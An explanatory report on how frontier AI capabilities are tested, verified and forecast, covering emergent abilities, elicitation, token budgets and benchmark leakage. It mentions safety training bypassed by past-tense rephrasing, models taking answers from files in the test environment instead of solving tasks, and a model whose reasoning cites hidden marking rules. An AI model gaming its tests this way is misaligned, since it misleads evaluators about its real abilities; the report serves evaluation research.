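# International verification and validation of emergent AI capabilities

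## What does it mean to verify or validate what an AI system can do?

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build them, and most of what outsiders know about a model's abilities comes from its developer. Verification means checking whether another party's claim is true, or whether that party is following an agreed rule. Validation means checking that a test measures what its designers say it measures, and that the results support the conclusion.

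Engineers have long verified and validated bridges, aircraft and software, usually starting from a specification, such as how many tonnes a bridge must carry. Most of what a frontier model turns out to be able to do has no such specification because of how companies make the model.

### How a frontier model comes by its abilities

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with over 100 contributing experts, describes the stages of building a model. A company first gathers and cleans an enormous collection of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and when the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run and change it. A language model is typically trained to predict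 the next word. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which is why compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, comes up so often in this field.

The next stage is post-training, in which the company trains the model further on selected examples, rewards the outputs it wants and penalises the ones it doesn't, and pauses occasionally to run tests. Finally, it connects the model to other software, such as a web browser, a memory or a tool for running programs. This connection doesn't change the model's weights, but a model that could only describe a break-in may now be able to attempt one.

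Nobody writes a model's abilities into it at any stage of training. An emergent capability is an ability that nobody built in deliberately and that appears as a model is scaled, trained further or given tools. Researchers dispute whether such abilities arrive suddenly or gradually. Training a model to predict the next word only roughly approximates what the company wants, and Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict what a new model will do. Developers also cannot determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, because current methods for interpreting these billions or trillions of numbers are unreliable, so a company has to test the model to find out what it can do.

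On 7 August 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had "Critical" hacking abilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests. It then paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI could not reach a firmer conclusion even though it had the weights, the training data and the staff who built the model.

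A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers a rule, a review or a meeting. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal rulebook, has two for hacking, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI defines "High" as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) against well-defended systems, or to meaningfully assist complex and stealthy intrusions. A model reaches "Critical" if it can do this kind of work against many hardened real-world systems without human help. Under the framework, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a "High" model before deploying it. A "Critical" model requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

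### The terms, applied to one claim

Suppose a company says its model cannot help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack. Several different activities can help check this claim, and people often use one word for all of them.

| Term | Meaning | Applied to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A structured test of what a model can do or tends to do | The company sets the model hacking exercises, or gives it to novices and records how far they get |
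| Validation | Checking that the test measures what its makers say, and that the results support the conclusion | A reviewer asks whether the exercises resemble a serious attack and whether the volunteers really were novices |
| Verification | Checking whether another party's claim is true, or whether it is keeping an agreed rule | A foreign institute repeats the test or goes through the records |
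| Transparency | Disclosure by an organisation of information about its models and methods | The company publishes its scores and describes its tests |

A company can be entirely transparent about its AI system and still be wrong about what the system can do, so outsiders need to check what it publishes. An inspector could confirm that the company ran its test exactly as described and still learn very little about the system if the test was poor.

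Standards bodies use some of these words differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its outline for a *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), takes its definitions from the quality standard ISO 9000. There, verification means checking that a product meets the specifications its builders worked to, and validation means checking that it meets the needs of its intended use. These definitions suit software written to order but fit a frontier model's hacking ability badly, since no customer specified that ability. The vocabulary is still unsettled. In August 2026 NIST published a further draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and asked the public how it should define testing, evaluation, validation and verification.

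In international affairs, verification always involves a second party. The closest thing to an official definition for AI comes from the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief that gives the view of the board's independent scientists and does not bind the UN. It defines verification in general as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". For frontier AI, it applies this to claims about the properties of a training run, the safety tests and protective measures a developer applied, the results of evaluations, the uses of the finished system, and the amount of compute. The verifier must be able to verify these claims without compromising the system's security or exposing proprietary information.

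The board's wording covers evaluation results, so an inspector could satisfy it by confirming that a score is genuine. Determining whether the score is meaningful requires validation. An international body that only confirmed scores could correctly certify one without establishing whether a novice using the model would be dangerous.

### Four questions about the claim

Anyone who wants to rely on the company's statement has to ask whether the test is sound, whether the testers ran it properly, whether they ran it on the model now in use, and whether the result will still hold next month.

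A sound test depends first on how the words in the claim are defined. "Novice", "serious" and "help" could each mean several things, and a tester who recruits computer science graduates will get a different answer from one who recruits people who have never written code. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021. A claim about hacking needs the same detail before anyone can test it.

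The next problem is the choice of test. Government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the testing network). Its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), asks evaluators to define in advance exactly what they are measuring and to justify their choice of tasks. It also separates automated tests of a model from human uplift studies, which compare people using the model with people using, for example, an internet search. An uplift study comes closest to testing the claim about novices. A cheaper substitute is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find hidden information or get past a system's defences. This shows what the model can do, but doesn't show how much a novice could do with it.

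The word "cannot" is also hard to justify, because testers may not have brought out the full ability of a model that fails. Trying to bring out that ability, through prompts, tools, extra training or more attempts, is called elicitation. OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. The company in the example can fairly say that its testers tried hard with certain methods and found no serious help for novices, but that doesn't establish that the model cannot provide it.

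A well-designed test can still give misleading results if it is run badly. If testers leave the model's safeguards on, a score of zero might mean only that the model refused. Testers may also allow too few attempts. Scores can be too high as well, because models sometimes find the answers online or in files left in the test environment instead of solving the problem. An average score doesn't reveal these errors, so the testing network asks evaluators to keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, along with the model version, the settings and the state of the safeguards. A verifier who receives only a summary cannot tell whether the test was run properly, and even a verifier with full logs needs an agreed standard to judge them by. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes consistent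 practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

The model that was tested may also differ from the one people use. A company may test one version in spring and sell another in summer after more post-training, or test the bare model and then release it with a browser and a way to run code. Even without a new version, NAAIMES warns, different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one of them stores the weights less precisely. The gap is widest when a company publishes the weights, because outside developers can then modify the model on their own machines, and a test of the original file does not cover the modified versions. The Chinese company Moonshot AI said in October 2026 that it would publish the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, according to the ChinaTechNews report *Moonshot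 Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

NIST notes that people generally treat evaluation results as time-bound, and that this limitation is particularly pronounced for AI. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. The August figure was correct for GPT-5, but a government that had used it to judge what OpenAI's customers could do would have been badly out of date within three months. An old model can also become more dangerous as users find better prompts and attach better tools. A claim about capability therefore needs a date and a version number, and ideally a statement of what would prompt the company to retest.

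### Claims about capability, tendency and process

The claim about the novice concerns capability, meaning what a model can do, and how well, under given conditions. A company might instead say that its model refuses to help a novice with an attack. That claim concerns propensity, or how the model tends to behave, and it could be true even of a model that is very good at hacking. People easily confuse "our model won't do that" with "our model can't do that". The difference matters because refusals are fragile. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to bypass a model's safety training.

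Other claims concern process, such as which tests a company ran, what data it used or how much compute went into training. Moonshot said that it had removed cyber-related data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training while keeping the model's general coding skills, and that this made the model less capable of cyberattacks. An auditor with access to the training records could check that the data was removed, but checking the reduced ability requires a hacking test. Moonshot could have reported the removal truthfully and still be mistaken about its effect, since a good programmer already has much of what a hacker needs.

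Process claims are often easier to verify. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of compute, the location of chips, the origin of training data and compliance with testing procedures among the things that verifiers can check now or soon, whereas many properties of the models themselves are hard even for their developers to verify. This is why so many proposals for international agreements rely on compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that countries might ideally approve a model on the strength of a safety case, a structured argument that it is acceptably safe, but that the science is too undeveloped, so it proposes thresholds for training compute as a proxy. The proxy is loose because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a powerful one, a technique called distillation, and gain much of the powerful model's ability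 with a fraction of the compute.

### Who makes the claims, and who doubts them

The company that built a model knows the most about it, because it has the training data, the internal test results and often a stronger model that it has not released. Its home state can demand some of this information, but may also want the company to beat its competitors. Independent evaluators have less at stake, but usually see only what the company shows them. International bodies such as the testing network pool methods among governments. The Next Web (2026), reporting on a UN scientific panel, puts the US share of the computing power behind the leading AI supercomputers at about three-quarters and China's at roughly 15%. Companies based in those two countries also build most frontier models, so almost every other government has to assess claims made by foreign companies.

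Such a government has practical reasons for doubt. Competition rewards companies for releasing models early, and a home state that regards AI as a military asset has little reason to disclose what its companies' models can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a state that takes precautions alone may weaken its own industry and still face the same hazards from other countries' systems. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) argues that countries might therefore refuse to bind their own companies unless they can see that rivals are doing the same. This is harder to check than nuclear material, which an inspector can measure. An inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, the same paper observes.

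A state can test a foreign model itself if the model is available. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) jointly evaluated the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly after its release. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. CAISI's assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, lists the agency's own findings on hacking alongside the developer's reported result.

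This is the most direct form of verification, but a reader in Beijing could ask the testers the same questions. Shen notes that the US models in the comparison were unnamed, which makes it hard for anyone else to repeat. CAISI is tasked with assessing "U.S. and adversary AI systems", and it belongs to an institute that seeks to advance American leadership in AI. These facts do not make the scores wrong, but they explain why a state whose systems are being tested might want a tester that answers to more than one government.

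Direct testing also requires access to the model. Governments could test Kimi K3 because Moonshot had released it. OpenAI had not yet released Astra when it announced its findings about the model, but said it would work with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations" to test it. Governments outside that group had to rely on the announcement.

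## Do AI capabilities appear suddenly or gradually?

OpenAI concluded that Astra might have "Critical" hacking abilities only the night before it told the public. Governments may get more warning than that if hacking ability improves steadily from one model to the next, because evaluators can follow the trend and prepare. If it jumps instead, evaluators could test a harmless model and find no sign that its successor will be dangerous.

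Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities arrive abruptly as models get larger, and whether anyone can predict when.

### The evidence for sudden jumps

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. The paper plots published test scores against training compute for families of language models, which are similar models that a developer trains at different sizes. Researchers count this compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. On eight tasks, with results from five model families, the smaller models did no better than chance, and scores rose sharply past a certain size.

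On simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion weights, which took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP, five times as much, before their scores rose. The scale at which an ability appears is therefore not fixed, and Wei and colleagues note that better training data could lower it.

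Another task, Word in Context, tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers found that even their largest model did no better than chance, and suggested that its basic design or training method might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times the compute, later beat chance without the redesign they had proposed. A plausible expert explanation of why models cannot do a task may therefore not hold for the next larger model.

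Methods for using a model showed the same pattern. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10²³ FLOP. An evaluator who tried it on a smaller model and found no benefit would have learned little about whether it would help a larger one.

### How scoring can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the chance *p* of getting each token right rises smoothly as models grow. If a test gives credit only when all *L* tokens are right, the expected score is roughly *p*ᴸ, which stays near zero as *p* first rises and then climbs quickly.

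The same arithmetic applies to a cyberattack with 50 steps that must all succeed:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 50 steps | Longest task the model completes about half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

Going from 90% to 99% means cutting the error rate to a tenth, which a developer might do gradually over several models. If each model halved the error rate of the one before, the chance of completing the attack would go from 0.5% to 8%, 28% and then 53%. Someone who tested all four models would see a steep but orderly climb, which would look like a sudden jump to someone who tested only the first and last.

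Small tests make this worse because they can miss low success rates. A model with a 0.5% chance of success on each task has about a 60% chance of failing all 100 tasks in a test, in which case the evaluator would record a zero. Multiplying the success rates of individual steps also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is not true of tokens. It is not quite true of hacking either, since a model can often retry a step that failed.

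"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that the reported jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, and tests this in three ways. First, GPT-3 models' jump on multiplication and addition problems disappeared when the score counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under the strict scoring. Second, many of the reported jumps came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and more than 92% of those appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when its answers were rescored with the Brier score, which takes into account how much probability a model gave to each option. Third, the paper produced artificial jumps in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough score.

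An article from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, suggested that the result could "perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". Schaeffer and colleagues make a smaller claim in the paper itself, writing that some reported jumps appear to be mirages and that their work does not rule out real ones.

Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is less reassuring than the article implied. A company whose network is under attack cares whether the whole attack succeeds. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure policymakers care about most may itself be all-or-nothing. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about an ability, evaluators can predict it by scoring the individual steps, but the danger to the public could still rise from negligible to serious over a few successive models.

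### Jumps that remain under gentler scoring

Later experiments found jumps that persist when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured models' accuracy, the probability they assigned to the right answer, and their Brier score on two large multiple-choice exams during training. All three improved abruptly once pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, fell below a threshold. Snell and colleagues also found jumps on two common tests under a continuous score.

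*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the mirage paper, helps explain why scoring that gives partial credit often isn't enough to make performance predictable. On a multiple-choice question, a model's score depends on how much probability it gives to the right answer and to each of the wrong ones. The probability of the right answer tends to rise predictably with compute, while the probabilities of the wrong answers fluctuate. On one science exam, the probability of the right answer alone tracked compute closely for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% once the right answer was compared with the other options, and the Brier score did not restore it.

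Whether a capability appears suddenly or gradually can also depend on chance. Developers normally train only one model at each size because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models hundreds of times on addition, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could add numbers longer than any in their training and a group that could not. The share of successful models rose gradually with size, but a series with one model at each size could show either a sudden jump or a smooth rise. The models still split into two groups when scored on a continuous scale.

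Zhao and colleagues saw something similar in a small commercial-style language model. They reset part of it and retrained it 80 times on the same mixture of news and exam questions. Some copies scored near 0% on the exam because they had not learned to answer in the required format, while others reached 25% or more. A model three times the size learned the format every time. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links such jumps, in experiments on models with up to 410 million weights, to the point in training when a model learns to connect particular parts of its input.

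These models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has trained a frontier model 80 times to see how much it varies. But if the finding also holds for frontier models, a company could repeat a training run with the same compute and data and get a model with different abilities, which tests of the first model would not cover. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that scoring explains some reported jumps but not all. It leaves open which jumps reflect a real change in a model's inner workings.

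### Predicting a large model from smaller ones

For a government, whether AI capabilities improve smoothly matters less than whether they can be predicted. Pre-training loss falls predictably as compute grows, and *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that loss also predicts a model's average score over many tests. These averages are of limited use for safety because regulators want to know about specific capabilities, such as hacking or biology.

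Scores on individual tests change much less regularly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from that study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores jumped, fell as models grew, moved up and down or showed no clear trend. Results also depended on details of the set-up. On a test of common sense, one group's models improved steadily and another's did not, even though the two groups had used some of the same training text.

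Fine-tuning, which means giving a model extra training on a particular kind of task, has made it somewhat easier to predict when an ability will appear. Snell and colleagues took models that could only guess on a test and fine-tuned them on that kind of question. The ability then appeared in weaker models than before, and training on more examples made it appear in weaker models still. They used this shift to estimate when a model would acquire the ability without fine-tuning. In the best cases, this worked for models trained with up to four times as much compute as the ones they fine-tuned. They checked the method on four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and language, using models with at most 13 billion weights.

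*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives small models part of the solution so that they score above zero, then uses the results to predict how well large models will do without help. The method might one day work for long tasks that a model carries out by itself, such as a network intrusion, but so far that is only a hope.

Some of the unpredictability may come from careless experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are very sensitive to their training settings. They could not reliably identify the trend in pre-training loss with 16 combinations of settings at each model size, but they could estimate it accurately with 256. Small errors still grew when they extended the trend to larger models. They also rely on earlier evidence that models with equal loss have equal abilities, which holds only if the training data stays the same. Rival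 companies use different data, so an inspector could not use loss to compare their models.

According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), most forecasting methods need either a family of models of several sizes or a large set of models that already score above zero on the task. A foreign institute usually gets only one finished model. The developer has the smaller versions, so an international body that wanted forecasts as well as test results would have to ask for them.

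### Gains after training

Existing models also become more capable as people find better prompts, connect tools, let them run for longer or train them further. Most of these gains need little compute compared with pre-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that post-training can shift performance substantially, so models with similar training compute differ widely in performance. A rule triggered only by training compute would miss much of this improvement.

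In fine-tuning experiments by Snell and colleagues, some models scored no better than chance on school mathematics problems when prompted with a few examples. The same models beat chance after fine-tuning, often on only a few hundred examples. An evaluator who had only prompted them would have reported that they lacked the ability, even though a user with modest resources could have brought it out by fine-tuning.

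Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) contains a larger example. Claude Mythos Preview is a model that the US company Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 to help them secure their software. Testers had access to the April version and an earlier one saved partway through development. The early version was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and the April version was much stronger. Anthropic could have changed several things in between, so the comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement. But anyone who tested the early version and applied the result to "Mythos Preview" would have underestimated the model that Anthropic's partners received.

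Running time and the number of attempts also affect whether a model succeeds. The UK's AI Security Institute gives models a simulated network to break into, called Cooling Tower. The April version of Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed it. If each attempt has a 30% chance and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes five attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A token limit that is high enough for testing older models can be too low for newer ones. In the institute's other simulation, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, stopped improving well before it had used 10 million tokens, while Epoch AI relied on runs of 100 million tokens for the newer models.

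### How well forecasters have done

To test whether Mythos Preview was a leap, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen hacking tests into a single index and drew a trend line from early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. A government planning by this trend would have expected a model as capable as Mythos Preview around November 2026, but Anthropic's partners had Mythos Preview in April.

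The index mostly measures exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI could not draw the same conclusion about finding flaws. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were searching much harder. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. No public test of flaw-finding was still hard enough to separate the best models. On several older tests of exploit development, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also scored too close to the maximum to tell them apart.

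In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that Mythos Preview broke the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time since earlier models. He adds that the renewed ability to make models larger was effectively a break in itself. On this reading, the surprise was what Anthropic chose to build, which a forecast based on compute might have captured but one based on dates could not.

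Forecasts of AI progress in general have mostly been too low. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. As part of a forecasting panel in August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

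Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he expected it to slow partway back to its old rate. He also underestimated small gains at the bottom of the scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, as the 50-step table shows. By the end of 2025 he had corrected for both, and his forecasts improved. However, he graded his own predictions, and the questions were ones that lent themselves to measurement.

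Other scorecards are more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was nearly exact for FrontierMath and for a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a hacking test. That was the largest miss, and it was in the field where governments most want warning. Forecasts can also overestimate the pace of progress. *AI 2027* is a widely read, detailed scenario of very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped create it, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

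People are also too confident in their forecasts. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half of them could be correct.

Measurements of AI capabilities become less certain near the frontier. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software task that a model can complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes predicting in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The leading figure was then about five hours. By early March, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too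 few tasks long enough to test the model. A threshold of 24 hours would have fallen inside that interval, so nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had crossed it.

### When to test, and how much margin to leave

A single test before release is too late for some risks and too early for others. OpenAI was worried about Astra while the model was still unreleased, and staff can misuse or lose control of a model during internal deployment, when a company uses a model it has not released. Some tests are therefore needed during training and before staff begin using the model. Others are needed after release, when a company adds tools or post-training, when outsiders find a much better way of using the model, and at fixed intervals in case nobody reports such a change.

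Evaluators can also get more warning from each test, provided they elicit the model's abilities well. They can record how many steps of an attack a model completes, use enough tasks to distinguish a 0.5% success rate from zero, and fine-tune the model on the dangerous task to see what a slightly more capable model might do.

Even so, a regime that acts only when a model reaches the dangerous level has no time to respond. It needs a lower warning level, whether crossing it leads to a company review or a meeting of governments, and someone has to justify how far below the dangerous level it sits. One option, based on the fine-tuning results, is to test a model trained with a quarter of the planned compute before deciding whether to train the full one. That factor of four comes from small models and ordinary exams, so a regulator would have to check that it holds for hacking or biology before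 relying on it.

Past forecasting errors are another basis for setting a safety margin. If Mythos Preview is a guide, seven months would be too thin, because that was the central estimate of a single surprise and the interval ran to 13 months. Margins measured in months also shrink when progress speeds up, so a six-month margin would last three months if the rate of progress doubled. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible.

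It would be safer to define the margin by ability, for instance as a stated success rate on shorter attacks, and to revise it whenever a new model performs better than forecast. A wide margin will sometimes halt work on a model that turns out to be harmless. Companies will accept these halts more readily if the regulator publishes its forecasts in advance and later reports its errors.

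## How well can a test show what a model can do?

A warning level is useful only if testers can tell whether a model has reached it. If a model breaks into a well-defended network even once, without having seen the solution, testers can be fairly sure it has that ability. If it fails, they know only that it did not succeed with the prompts, tools and time they gave it.

Tests put a lower bound on what a model can do. A company that wants to release a model, or a government that wants to know whether a foreign model is dangerous, needs an upper bound, a level of ability the model does not exceed. To establish one from failed attempts, someone also has to show that the testers tried as hard as an attacker would and that a model that fails the test would also fail at the real task.

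### What 100 failures can rule out

Suppose testers give a model 100 independent attempts at an attack and it fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 100 failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. When *p* is 3%, this is just under 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3%, but they cannot rule out 1% or 2%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

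| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate the testers cannot rule out (95% confidence) | Successes at that rate in a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below these limits, or zero. But 100 failures cannot reliably distinguish a harmless model from one that succeeds 2% of the time. If criminals ran the second model a million times, they would succeed about 20,000 times.

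The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If testers use one badly worded prompt 100 times, every attempt may fail for the same reason, and they will learn little more than they would from one attempt. An attacker can also search for the prompt, tool or target that works best, so the success rate may be higher outside the laboratory.

### Best performance and dependable performance

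Testers also have to decide whether to measure what a model can do at its best or what it does every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four versions that differ only in details. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how a model would do with four tries at each version in a group, or 16 tries in all.

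| Model | Right on a single try | At least one of 16 tries right | All 16 tries right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

Almost every model could get at least one answer right in almost every group, but the models differed widely in how consistently they answered correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right. Even the perfect scores are uncertain, because with 136 groups the 95% confidence interval around 100% extends down to 97.3%.

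The errors clustered on particular questions. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, it would get all 16 right about 70% of the time, but because of the clustering, the actual figure is higher. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and errors on the other three versions were rare. A tester who happened to choose one of those three would have missed the weakness.

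These results probably make the models look less dependable than they are on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People also made mistakes: individuals working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

An average score on a single try measures neither a model's best performance nor its dependability. Best performance matters most for misuse, since an attacker can keep trying until something works. Dependability matters more when the model is used as a safeguard, because a filter that stops nine attacks out of ten still lets one through.

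### Stopping a model too soon

A capable model may fail a test because testers did not give it enough time. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 OpenAI and Anthropic models on seven benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The models could use up to 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark, and could submit up to 999 answers on most benchmarks. Scores on several software, mathematics and hacking tests kept rising well past the limits that published evaluations normally use, while scores on a medical benchmark levelled off within the usual limit.

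UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* expresses the hacking results as a time horizon, which resembles METR's measure of task length but requires success 80% of the time instead of half. For the best models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that relied on tests with the smaller budget would have underestimated how good the models were and how fast they were improving.

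A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would need. A model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week's work. UK AISI's simulated network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

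McFadyen and colleagues chose simple methods that would work on any benchmark, so even their highest scores are lower bounds on what the models can do. In the hacking tests, the models also received feedback on whether they had succeeded, which helped them decide whether to continue. This feedback is fair for hacking, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked, but it would overstate a model's ability in fields where nobody can check the answer quickly.

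Tokens are only one part of elicitation. *Frontier Lag*, a 2026 audit of academic AI studies, reports that in METR's work on tasks that models carry out by themselves, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions. If two institutes elicit the same model's capabilities differently, their results could therefore differ by more than the gap between model generations.

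### Leaked questions and faulty marking

A test can overstate a model's ability as well as understate it. If test questions appear in a model's training data, the model may reproduce the answers from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes this problem in a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the bugs. Each model could reproduce the original programmer's repair or exact details of the problem description for some bugs. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

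More recent cases are worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four models with public weights that had been through pre-training but not post-training. After answering a question from HumanEval, a programming test, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued by writing out the next four questions in order with their model solutions, including a spelling mistake in the original. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval in this way. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, its average score across 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place among the four models to last. It could presumably have solved some of those questions without having seen them, so its true level probably lies between the two scores.

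The same paper found signs of leaked tests in Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. On 9 of 63 tasks, an automatic judge found that the model's written reasoning mentioned rules that appeared only in the hidden marking tests. For the earlier Kimi K3, this happened on one task. Kimi K3.1 Pro also scored 83.8% on a set of familiar programming tasks and 68.0% on versions that other researchers had changed slightly. Some of that drop could be because the changed tasks were harder.

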